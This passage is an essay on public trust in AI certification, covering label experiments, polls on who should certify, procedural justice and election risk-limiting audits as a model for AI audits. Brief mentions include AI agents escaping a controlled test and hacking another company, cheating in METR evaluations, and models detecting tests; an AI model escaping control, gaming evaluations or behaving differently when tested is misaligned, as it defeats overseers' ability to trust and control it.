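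McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, sees ambivalence in the juries' findings, and the votes on kidney transplants give her some support. Of the 36 jurors, 33 chose the system without explanations, yet 13 considered it at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation. The organisers acknowledged that the choice between accuracy and explanation may also have been artificial, because a simpler, readable model sometimes performs as well as an opaque one.

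### Explanation against certification

A larger limitation of both the juries and the slider studies is that researchers stated each system's accuracy as a fact, and participants had no reason to doubt it. A certificate is only evidence of accuracy, and people may not know or trust the body that issues it. Someone who would accept a system they knew to be 95 per cent accurate might still refuse it if they had only a certifier's word for that figure.

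In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system diagnoses a rash from a photograph. Respondents saw pairs of visits and chose one from each pair. The visits differed at random in several respects, including how well the AI performed, whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it, and whether a clinician was present. People were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed specialists than if it did worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18 points and FDA approval added 11.

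Approval therefore mattered even to people who already knew how well the AI performed. It might matter more to real patients, who rarely have a performance figure and would have to infer quality from the approval. But Bracic and colleagues did not include an explanation of the diagnosis as one of the features, so their results cannot show whether people would accept a certificate instead of an explanation.

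There is very little evidence on how people weigh explainability against certification. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 experiments and found that effectiveness mattered most in 17 of 30 applications. Explainability came first in a South African study of 300 people and last in a Chinese study of 396 patients. Some experiments compared explainability with performance and others compared governance with performance, but by the review's own classification, none included both explainability and governance, the category where certification most naturally belongs.

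Even studies that compare explainability with performance have produced conflicting results. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology survey in which explainability accounted for 26.6 per cent of patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6 per cent. About 42 per cent said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision. This looks like the opposite of the juries' verdict. One possible reason is that the survey's accuracy options were too similar. Zhang and colleagues warn that a feature looks unimportant in such a survey if its options hardly differ. Another is that the statement about tracing decisions included the clinician, and some patients may be content not to understand a system as long as their doctor does.

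Explanations can also affect how much people trust a system. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study in which explaining the particular case raised trust in an AI diagnosis, while explaining how the system worked in general did not significantly raise it immediately. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, people who used the AI's explanations more trusted it more, while people who used the underlying sources more trusted it less. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one participant said. The correlations were fairly small and don't establish causation, but they fit the suspicion that explanations often serve as reassurance, which can raise acceptance without making it any more warranted.

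### What a rejected applicant is owed

Surveys cannot settle one objection to certificates, which is that people are owed reasons they can dispute, however good the system's record. Suppose an employer uses a certified system that is 95 per cent accurate to screen 1,000 applicants. About 50 of them will get the wrong decision. The certificate is the same for all 1,000, so it cannot help any of them find out whether they are among the 50. To contest a rejection, an applicant needs to know something about her own case, for example that the system treated two years spent caring for a parent as unemployment. An accurate decision can also rest on grounds the employer has no right to use, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity, and a count of correct decisions would not reveal that.

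Lawmakers had partly provided for this by the time the juries met. American lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people the right to contest a fully automated decision with serious effects and to have a human intervene. However, it put the right to an explanation of the decision in a recital, which is not binding.

Defenders of certification can reply that reasons and proof of safety serve different purposes. A certificate helps a hospital or regulator decide in advance whether a system should be used, whereas reasons help a person challenge a decision that affected her. Either can exist without the other. A lender could give clear reasons for every refusal while using a model that is wrong half the time, and a stroke detector could be very reliable without giving reasons. People still value crash-test ratings even though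 the ratings don't settle who caused a particular accident.

People seem willing to ask for both an explanation and a tested record. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* describes a separate set of citizens' juries, whose participants worried that AI would leave hiring decisions unexplained and wanted an external auditing body to set and enforce guidelines for employers.

The reply is right about the purposes, but it doesn't supply the reasons. If a system is opaque, nobody can say truthfully why it rejected the applicant. Data scientists who met the ICO insisted that an explanation must justify the decision truthfully and not misrepresent the rationale to appease someone. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest also showing users a simpler model's result, but, as with triage, a readable model doesn't explain the opaque one.

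A person could instead reconsider the case from scratch and give their own reasons. This is probably the best remedy available for an opaque system, provided the reviewer is willing to disagree with the system. But one juror predicted that doctors would sometimes wrongly follow a machine that is almost always right. A certificate could make this worse by giving the reviewer another reason to defer.

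The two purposes are also less separate than the reply suggests, because complaints are part of the evidence about performance. A hospital can find out whether patients its tool ranked low got worse in the waiting room, but an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. A wrongful rejection therefore goes unrecorded unless the applicant can show that it was wrong. Fewer applicants can do that without being given reasons, so the system's record looks better than it should. Certificates based on such records are likely to be least reliable in some of the fields where jurors most wanted explanations.

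Opacity can also shield the people in charge from blame. Nussberger and colleagues describe how officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" when a Covid-19 vaccine scheme put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The algorithm was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. A duty to give reasons would have made that excuse hard to sustain, while a certificate might have made it more convincing.

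None of this shows that every decision needs an explanation. Human explanations are often self-serving, as some of the ICO's industry participants pointed out, and a stroke patient in an ambulance cannot use one. Explanations matter most when people can use them to contest a decision or get a different one next time, and when no later outcome will reveal a mistake. They can matter in medicine too. One Coventry juror thought an explanation of a kidney match would matter only if something went wrong and led to an inquiry, but an opaque system could not explain the match then either.

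## How labels and the certifier's identity affect trust

Few patients would read even the short certificate for the triage tool. If they see any sign of it in the waiting room, it will probably be a label, a logo showing that the tool passed an audit, perhaps with the name of the body that awarded it. In experiments, such labels modestly raise people's stated trust in AI, and people prefer labels awarded by a government or a non-profit to those awarded by a company. None of the experiments shows whether people would trust a label less if the audit behind it were poor.

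### One label, before and after

In an early Swiss study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302. They used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. It has 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Companies apply voluntarily. Outside auditors check the service against each criterion, a separate committee reviews their report, and the company must fix any failures. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. The foundation designed it for digital services in general, and no heading covers an AI system's accuracy.

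The survey participants matched the Swiss census by age and gender. Each chose one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). For each use, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the label, answered questions about it, and rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had the label.

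| Average rating (0 to 100) | Without label | With label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

All four rises were statistically significant, and the researchers class them as small to medium. Even with the label, people trusted the high-stakes AI less than they had trusted the low-stakes AI without one. Individual changes varied a lot (the standard deviation for high-stakes trust was 18 points), so the label probably made little difference to many people.

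The label seems to have helped more when the stakes were high, and 63 per cent of participants said they would prefer to have one in those situations. But the researchers tested each rise in ratings separately and did not test whether the rises differed. The low-stakes ratings also started higher, so they had less room to rise.

A bigger weakness is that nobody gave a second rating without the label. Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped for, especially as the survey had just asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision (71 per cent said yes). The label's owner also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, though the researchers say they ran the study independently.

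### What the label left out

Only 55 per cent of the survey participants thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. Another 21 per cent thought it didn't, and the rest couldn't say.

The interviews help explain why. Most of the interviewees' worries were about data, such as who stores it and who else gets to see it, and the label eased these worries. But they also wanted to know how well the AI performed, which the label didn't tell them. One asked whether the AI had been right 99 per cent of the time or only 80, and some thought a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust". They also noticed that the label didn't explain why the auditors considered it ethical to use AI for that purpose.

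Some of the label's wording was also a problem. The security criteria covered what 11 of the 12 interviewees had expected from the word, but the criteria for "fair user interaction" did so for only two. Someone who takes "fair" to mean that a hiring system treats women and men alike may be relying on a check that the auditors never made. One interviewee dismissed all four headings as "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". Another worried about having too many labels and pointed to organic food, which already had 20.

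### Labels against a control group

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that fix the main weakness of the Swiss survey by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. Nova University Lisbon's repository holds the peer-reviewed manuscript accepted by the journal *Psychology & Marketing*. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used "MyJob", a fictional AI system, to decide whom to interview. Some also saw a fictional label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant. All participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, their trust in MyJob's competence, their trust in its goodwill and integrity, and their intention to use systems like it.

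The second experiment added a more detailed label listing seven principles from a European Commission expert group. The third used only the detailed label and included three more fictional systems.

| Participants | Label | Rise in trust in competence | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| (same experiment) | Detailed | 2.63 | 2.46 |
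| 846, nearly all in Britain | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The third experiment is the best guide because its sample was meant to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The first two used volunteers recruited through social media, with an average age of about 28. The third experiment's effects were the smallest, at a little over a tenth of the scale, close to those in the Swiss survey for high-stakes uses.

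It also compared high-stakes systems, for job and university applications, with low-stakes ones that recommended music or television series. Participants saw the high-stakes systems as more consequential, but the label raised trust by about the same amount for both. This conflicts with the Swiss result. I put more weight on the newer study because it had a control group, a larger sample, and a direct test of whether the stakes changed the label's effect.

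De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat the label as shorthand and assume the certifier has already allowed for the higher risk. That assumption is safe only if the criteria get stricter as the stakes rise. If a certifier gave a music recommender and a hiring system the same label after the same checks, trust in both would increase by the same amount.

People also read more into the label than an audit could establish. An audit might show that a hiring system treats applicants consistently, but not that it cares about them. Participants rated goodwill and integrity by indicating how far they agreed with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". In the third experiment, the label raised these ratings by 0.94, slightly more than it raised ratings of competence.

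### Trust in systems without a label

In the third experiment, participants also rated a second system, which they were told had not received a label. Those who had seen a label on the first system rated the second one's competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label at all. Their intention to use it was also about 0.3 points lower. Their goodwill ratings were lower too, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

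So a label can reduce trust in developers without it, even if their products are as good as before. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the experiment drew attention to the missing label, whereas a hospital's website is unlikely to mention that its triage tool doesn't have one.

Whether people are right to trust an unlabelled system less depends largely on how many developers apply. Suppose half of all triage tools are sound, and an audit passes 95 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the rest. (These figures are invented.) If every developer applies, a tool with the label has about a 90 per cent chance of being sound and a tool without it has about a 5 per cent chance, so patients should be very wary of unlabelled tools. But if only one developer in ten applies, and the applicants are typical, an unlabelled tool still has a 48 per cent chance of being sound. Its missing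 label is hardly evidence of anything. (Applicants may not be typical, since certification can attract the less trustworthy.)

Scharowski and colleagues point out that when labels are voluntary, the public cannot tell a product that failed its audit from one that was never audited. The loss of trust also gives developers a reason to get a label quickly, and the least demanding certifier may be the fastest.

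### Who awards the label

In the Swiss survey, 49 per cent of participants said the government should be responsible for awarding a label, 37 per cent said a non-governmental organisation (NGO), and 5 per cent said a company. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2023), published in the *European Journal of Marketing*, tested this preference in an experiment. It randomly assigned 404 people in Britain, matched to the population by gender, age and ethnicity, to one of four kinds of certifier: the government, an NGO, a commercial third party, or the company itself, declaring that it met an industry standard.

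Every participant read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards, so only the certifier's identity differed. Participants rated their approval of that certifier for eight uses of AI in social services, public safety, health and finance. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for the NGO, 4.19 for the commercial third party and 4.17 for self-declaration.

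The government's lead was statistically significant over the two business options but not over the NGO. The researchers had chosen Britain partly because trust in government there was low by European standards, so this was a fairly hard test for the government. Its advantage appeared only in health and safety, and participants had no clear preference in finance and social services.

Blösser and Weihrauch also combined the four options into two groups and found that non-profit certifiers scored higher than for-profit ones (4.63 versus 4.18). But the for-profit group includes companies that certify themselves, so the comparison mixes a dislike of profit with a dislike of self-assessment. The NGO did not score significantly higher than the commercial third party.

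Surprisingly, participants approved of commercial certifiers hardly more than of companies vouching for themselves. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, only a third party can certify. Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that many people don't understand the difference between certification and self-declaration, or assume that a company making a declaration has proper internal controls. Alternatively, people may understand the difference but doubt that a for-profit auditor is really independent. Explaining the process would help if people misunderstand it, but not if they doubt the auditor's independence.

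The ranking of certifiers also depends on which options researchers give respondents. Blösser and Weihrauch cite an earlier survey of 6,054 people in five countries, who trusted universities and research bodies most to develop and govern AI, and governments and commercial organisations least. That survey did not ask about certification, but it suggests that the government might not have ranked first if "a university" had been an option.

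### What Americans want from the government

American polls seem at first to favour independent experts over the government. Brundage and colleagues cite polling as evidence that the public prefers independent experts to direct government testing. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that, in a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 72 per cent of US adults thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48 per cent thought the government should and 37 per cent thought each company should.

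These figures add up to 157 per cent, so respondents could favour more than one tester, and at least one in five must have wanted both independent experts and the government. In the same survey, 54 per cent wanted the government to create the rules for AI companies, which is consistent with wanting outsiders to do the testing.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found the same combination in a June poll of 1,690 adults. Mandatory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment had the support of 89 per cent, and 80 per cent supported federal authority to block a risky system, so at least 69 per cent supported both. The public may well prefer independent testers, but these results are no evidence that it wants the government to stay out.

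Three polls from the autumn of 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, found strong demand for outside control:

- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Only 24 per cent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74 per cent had not so much or none.
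- A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, asked whether AI companies had gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent thought they had not, and most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.
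- In an AP-NORC poll, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

Voters can want the government to regulate AI without trusting it to do so well. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Yet in the poll behind Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. When another Fox News poll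 asked who should oversee the technology, 28 per cent of voters chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

Trust in a government certifier may also change with the party in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Republicans had been more sceptical than Democrats of the government's ability to regulate AI, but that this had reversed by February 2026, under a Republican president.

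The label "independent experts" has an advantage in polls over any real certifier because it describes the testers as impartial and competent. "The government" or "Congress", by contrast, reminds respondents of an institution with a record. A real evaluator has a name, a funder and perhaps a contract with the developer, and support for it could be much lower once people knew these details.

### What stated trust says about behaviour

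Participants in these label experiments read a description of an AI system, rather than using one, and rated how they thought they would feel or act. Scharowski and colleagues justified this with earlier work proposing that responses to imagined scenarios correspond to real-life behaviour. This may hold on average, but the experiments made labels unusually easy to act on. Participants had to look at the label, could read an explanation of it, and gave up nothing by choosing the labelled system. A real buyer might not notice the label, might never have heard of the certifier, or might have to pay more for the labelled product.

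De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their label was new to participants and that they did not check whether participants perceived it as intended. If the label became common, people might come to rely on it, as they do with some organic labels, or they might stop noticing it.

"Intention to use" is also an odd measure for systems that people can't easily opt out of. A better measure of a job applicant's acceptance of MyJob might be whether she appeals a rejection or asks for a human to review it. For driverless cars and medical AI, there is at least some evidence of what riders and patients actually do.

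The polls are also limited because they show that people want AI systems tested, but not whether people would rely on the results. A person can support independent review and still refuse to let a certified system diagnose her.

### Would a poor audit work just as well?

None of these experiments varied the quality of the audit behind the label. The Swiss survey used one real label with one audit procedure. Blösser and Weihrauch changed the certifier and kept the standards the same. De Almeida and colleagues told everyone who saw a label that a panel of experts had verified the system. The experiments show that a label backed by an apparently sound audit raises stated trust, but we don't know whether a label backed by a poor audit would raise it less.

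In the hypothetical market for triage tools, where half the tools are sound, the good audit raises a labelled tool's chance of being sound from 50 per cent to about 90 per cent. An audit that passed 80 per cent of the unsound tools would raise it only to about 54 per cent. If patients' trust rises by the same amount in both cases, almost all the rise in the second case is unwarranted.

The closest thing to a test is the second experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, which compared a simple label with a detailed one. The detailed label added the names of seven principles but no evidence of how well MyJob met them, and trust in MyJob's competence still rose by another half a point. This could be reasonable, since a list of criteria tells people what the certifier looked at, although a careless certifier can print the same list.

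People might respond to better evidence if they saw it. In the clinic experiment by Bracic and colleagues, a system's performance affected people's choices much more than government approval did. The Swiss interviewees asked for accuracy figures, and Scharowski and colleagues recommend putting performance indicators on labels or alongside them. A label for the triage tool could briefly state that it missed 6 of 200 urgent patients, though this would help only if the certifier had counted honestly.

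Researchers could easily test whether trust in a label depends on what people are told about the audit. Everyone would see the same label for the triage tool. One group would read that outside testers had checked 4,000 randomly chosen visits, and a second that the developer had picked 40 visits itself and paid a firm to confirm the arithmetic. A third would see the label with no description, as most patients would. If the first two groups trusted the tool equally, better descriptions of audits would do little to protect the public. If the first group trusted it more than the second, and the third trusted it as much as the first, people would be assuming that unexplained labels reflect rigorous audits. A developer could then get the same trust from the cheaper audit by leaving out the details.

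## How visible procedure earns acceptance

A developer will find it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a rigorous one if the public can watch the audit. Watching may also make people more willing to accept a result they dislike. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s under the name *procedural justice*, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as opposed to the fairness of the decision itself. Their findings should encourage certifiers but are also a little worrying, because people respond to signs of a fair procedure even when those signs make no difference to the result.

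### Why people accept decisions that go against them

*Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, describes laboratory experiments with mock trials. In some trials each side presented its own evidence, and in others an investigator working for the court gathered it. People, including those who lost, tended to consider the trial fairer when each side presented its own evidence. Thibaut and Walker argued that people who can't decide the verdict still want to control what the judge hears, because they expect that to produce a better verdict.

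In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also treat a procedure as a sign of how an authority regards them. People want a chance to speak (*voice*), a decision-maker who applies the same rules to everyone (*neutrality*), and respect.

In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations against each other with about 180 students who had to meet a target in a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and the rest could not give it at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, as Thibaut and Walker would have predicted. But students who spoke too late still rated the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, which control over the target cannot explain.

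The second result means that a hospital could make patients feel better about its triage tool by consulting them and then ignoring everything they said. Letting people express their views can therefore make them more likely to accept a system without giving them any better reason to accept it.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed earlier research and reported that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result was fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A patient who waited three hours will probably stay annoyed about the wait however fairly the certifier acted. But she may still come to trust the certifier, which matters more to the certifier than her satisfaction with one decision.

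Patients could have a voice by helping to choose the audit criteria, but most will only see an audit as outsiders. Neutrality is the quality a certifier can most easily show them.

### Access to the algorithm or reasons for the decision

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) applied procedural justice to decisions by algorithms. He distinguished *accessibility*, whether outsiders can access and examine the algorithm, from *explainability*, whether the person affected learns the reason for its decision. Participants read about either a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud, in descriptions that varied in how accessible and how well explained the algorithm was. Explanations affected trust more than access did, but the effects were inconsistent across the two situations.

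FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replication studies, reports mixed results from a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access mattered too.

The difference matters to certifiers because an audit of an opaque system is a form of access. Somebody competent has examined the system on the public's behalf, but a rejected applicant still doesn't know why she was rejected. Audits will build less trust than explanations would if Grimmelikhuijsen's original result holds, but they have more to offer if the replication is right.

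### When openness raises legitimacy

Certifiers can let people watch a decision being made, which researchers call *fishbowl transparency*, or they can decide in private and give their reasons afterwards. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) compared these approaches in experiments in which participants read about decisions in schools. Careful reasons given after a closed meeting could make participants significantly more willing to accept how the decision was made. Letting them see the whole meeting improved on this only if the people in the meeting argued respectfully and rationally. In the 2014 published version, De Fine Licht and colleagues describe as naïve the common belief that more transparency simply brings more legitimacy.

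The effect of openness also depends on the subject of the decision. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) argued that openness is less effective when a decision trades human life or well-being against something else. Her experiment, with over 1,000 participants, showed that the type and degree of transparency have different effects in different policy areas, according to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014). Many people find it offensive to see officials put a price on a life, even though every health service has to do so in some form.

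Safety certificates involve many such trade-offs. If a certifier announces that the triage tool may miss up to 3 per cent of urgent patients, it is openly saying that some missed emergencies are acceptable. Some people will trust the certifier less for this than if it had issued a logo without the figure. The certifier should publish the figure anyway, because patients and hospitals can't judge the certificate without it.

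This suggests aiming for a procedure that still looks good when people watch it closely, such as the one American election officials have.

### Checking a counting machine without reading its software

Most American ballots contain several contests, so officials count them by machine. Voters can't inspect the machine's software, and even experts can't guarantee that it is free of bugs or tampering. In their introduction to election audits, Lindeman and Stark (2012) recommend making the result *software independent*, so that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Paper ballots make this possible because voters can see their own marks, and people can read those marks later without the machine.

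A *risk-limiting audit* uses paper ballots to check a machine's vote count. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's result. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that, if the reported winner actually lost, the audit will stop before a full hand count.

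Suppose the machine count has Ana beating Ben by 55 per cent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. The method below, ballot polling, comes from *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates.

1. Write down the number 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for Ana, multiply the number by 1.1. If it is for Ben, multiply it by 0.9.
3. Stop and confirm the result if the number reaches 20. Otherwise draw another ballot.
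4. If the number stays low and the officials decide to stop sampling, count everything by hand.

The multipliers compare the reported result with a tie. In a tie, half the ballots would be for Ana, so if the report is right, a ballot for her is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely as it would be in a tie, and a ballot for Ben is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as likely.

| Ballots drawn | For Ana | For Ben | The number | What happens |
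|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 0 | 21.1 | The audit stops |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 1.65 | The audit continues |
| 600 | 330 | 270 | 20.2 | The audit stops |
| 600 | 300 | 300 | 0.05 | The audit continues |

If the reported shares are right, the audit takes about 600 ballots on average, though luck can make it much shorter or longer.

The audit can stop at 20 because the number behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1. If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to add 10 per cent or take 10 per cent away, so the game is fair and she still has £1 on average. If she plans to leave on reaching £20, she can't succeed more than one time in twenty, or she would make an average profit from a fair game. If Ana lost, the odds are worse than fair and the chance is smaller still. So a wrong result has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the audit, whether the cause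 was a bug, a broken scanner or fraud.

The sample an election audit needs hardly depends on how many people voted. In California's 2008 presidential contest, Barack Obama's reported share was 61.1 per cent of 13.7 million ballots. Lindeman and Stark calculate that, with a 10 per cent risk limit, roughly 97 ballots could have confirmed that he won. Close contests need far larger samples, because a small error could change the winner. At the same risk limit, a 52 per cent share would take about 3,860 ballots.

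### Dice and observers

The audit's arithmetic is valid only if nobody can choose which ballots the auditors draw, so Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice at a public ceremony. The digits form a starting value, or *seed*, which a published formula turns into a long list of ballot numbers. Anyone who saw the dice can run the formula themselves and check that officials pulled the right ballots.

When Merced County, California, audited two city contests in 2011, it used people instead of dice to generate the random seed for choosing ballots. Four people present each contributed two digits, so three of them could not have fixed the sample without the fourth. The county had already posted a computer reading of all 7,120 ballots online, which meant nobody could quietly correct a reading after learning which ballots the auditors would check. The auditors then read 198 ballots by eye, and every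 one matched the computer reading.

Observers can follow each of these steps with a pocket calculator, and the losing candidate's supporters have every reason to look for a mistake. But they can't see whether somebody replaced the ballots in storage the week before. Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" unless officials can show that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

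### Whether voters believe the audit

Many voters don't share mathematicians' confidence in a sample of 600 ballots. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, asked 105 Americans to imagine an election with about three million voters. When participants read only a general description of the audit, 70 per cent thought it would or might strengthen their confidence in the result. After they learned how many ballots the auditors would check, 44 per cent thought so, and negative answers rose from 17 to 45 per cent.

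Participants lost confidence because the samples were far smaller than they wanted. The real samples ranged from 51 to 2,372 ballots, while the typical participant wanted to check 6.9 per cent of the total, or roughly 200,000. The study was small, and nobody taught the participants why a small random sample is enough. Still, they lost confidence even though the study overstated the audit's certainty. It told them that auditors were "99% certain" of the outcome, but a 1 per cent risk limit only means that a wrong outcome has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting through the audit.

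In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, a larger experiment with 2,000 Americans, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) tested which features of an audit matter to voters. Telling people only that an audit had confirmed a presidential result had no measurable effect on their confidence. Adding that the audit had changed the total by 0.02 per cent, or even by 1 per cent, slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but not confidence that the election was accurate and secure.

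Participants then compared pairs of imaginary counties and chose the one whose election they found more reliable. These features varied at random:

- Publishing the audit's results had the largest effect, and keeping them from the public did the most harm.
- Checking 10 per cent of the votes inspired more confidence than checking 1 per cent.
- An outside contractor inspired more confidence than election officials did, but only among Republicans and independents. Democrats trusted contractors less, probably because they remembered the partisan review of Arizona's 2020 vote by a company called Cyber Ninjas.
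- Finding 100 miscounted ballots instead of none made no clear difference.

*Trust in the Count* (Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues, version accepted by *Public Opinion Quarterly*) concludes that how officials conduct an audit matters more than what it finds. This fits a 2024 survey experiment with more than 6,000 Americans, in which a graphic that explained the audit in easy steps raised confidence more than one that showed the results, though both helped (The Elections Group, *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings*). The effect was limited to the place whose audit people had read about. The Elections Group offers such graphics to election officials as templates, so it has some interest in their success.

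In a national survey cited by Verified Voting (2025), which campaigns for risk-limiting audits, 61 per cent of voters wanted them in their state after learning what they were, and 14 per cent did not. But the same group's *Bridging the knowledge gap* (2026) describes voters as confident in their own state's system while knowing little or nothing about how it works, so much of the confidence that audits are supposed to create may exist without them.

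Survey results may not carry over to real elections. During the 2024 campaign, researchers sent conservative voters in Texas messages meant to increase their trust in elections, though not specifically about audits. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the messages did not raise general confidence, although similar messages had worked well in surveys. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab (2023) had noted that very little research had tested whether audits increase confidence.

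Sound evidence can also fail to reach the people who doubt it. For *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) had to assemble the audit results themselves, because states report them in very different ways and nobody compiles them. In the survey by Jaffe and colleagues, only 13 per cent of Republicans believed that machines and officials miscount fewer than 1 per cent of ballots, and most thought the figure was above 5 per cent.

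An audit can reassure voters without protecting them well. Voters prefer auditors to check a large fixed share of the ballots, but a fixed share can be far more or less than needed. One per cent of 13.7 million ballots is 137,000, when 97 might be enough. In a town with 7,000 voters and a 55 to 45 result, one per cent is only 70, which would usually be too few. Officials who wanted only to please voters would advertise a large percentage and not explain what happens if the sample looks bad.

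### What AI tests can borrow

The election audit depends on paper ballots that contain the right answer, and nothing equivalent exists for judging whether an AI model is safe. Testers can compare the model's answers with what experts consider right, but the experts may disagree, and nobody can check everything the model might do. An election is also over by the time the audit begins, whereas a certificate for an AI system is partly a forecast about cases that haven't happened yet.

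Narrow tools come closer. For the triage tool, patients' records show, at least roughly, who turned out to need immediate care. Suppose the hospital had 60,000 adult emergency visits last year. A public audit might go like this:

1. The certifier publishes its criteria, including how doctors should judge urgency and how many misses the tool may have.
2. The hospital gives every visit a number. The developer runs the tool on all 60,000 and posts a digital fingerprint of the results, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single rating.
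3. Patients' representatives, nurses and a rival developer roll dice to select 4,000 visits.
4. Doctors who can't see the tool's ratings judge how urgent each visit was.
5. The certifier compares the two sets of ratings and publishes every kind of mistake with its count.

Nobody would need to publish a patient's record. The developer couldn't choose easy cases or improve its answers after the draw. The audit would still inherit any fault in the records, such as the one that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. It would also test the system on last year's patients, who may differ from next year's.

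Fixing the criteria beforehand transfers well to AI and takes little effort. Lindeman and Stark insist that officials agree on how to interpret ballots before an audit starts, because a faint mark is easier to dismiss when you know whom it hurts. AI testers face similar ambiguities, such as the cheating that METR had to decide how to score. Without a fixed rule for such cases, a certifier could pick whichever figure supported the verdict it wanted. The criteria should also specify what happens after a failure. A hospital, for example, can go back to manual triage. This isn't equivalent to a full recount, but it protects patients while someone looks for the fault.

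Public sampling works less well for general-purpose models because there is no complete list of future requests to draw from, and a published list of test questions may end up in the next model's training data. Certifiers could keep the questions secret, post a fingerprint of the whole set, draw a sample in public, and release the questions they used afterwards. Outsiders would then know that nobody had swapped difficult questions for easy ones. This wouldn't make the questions representative or stop a model from detecting that it was being tested.

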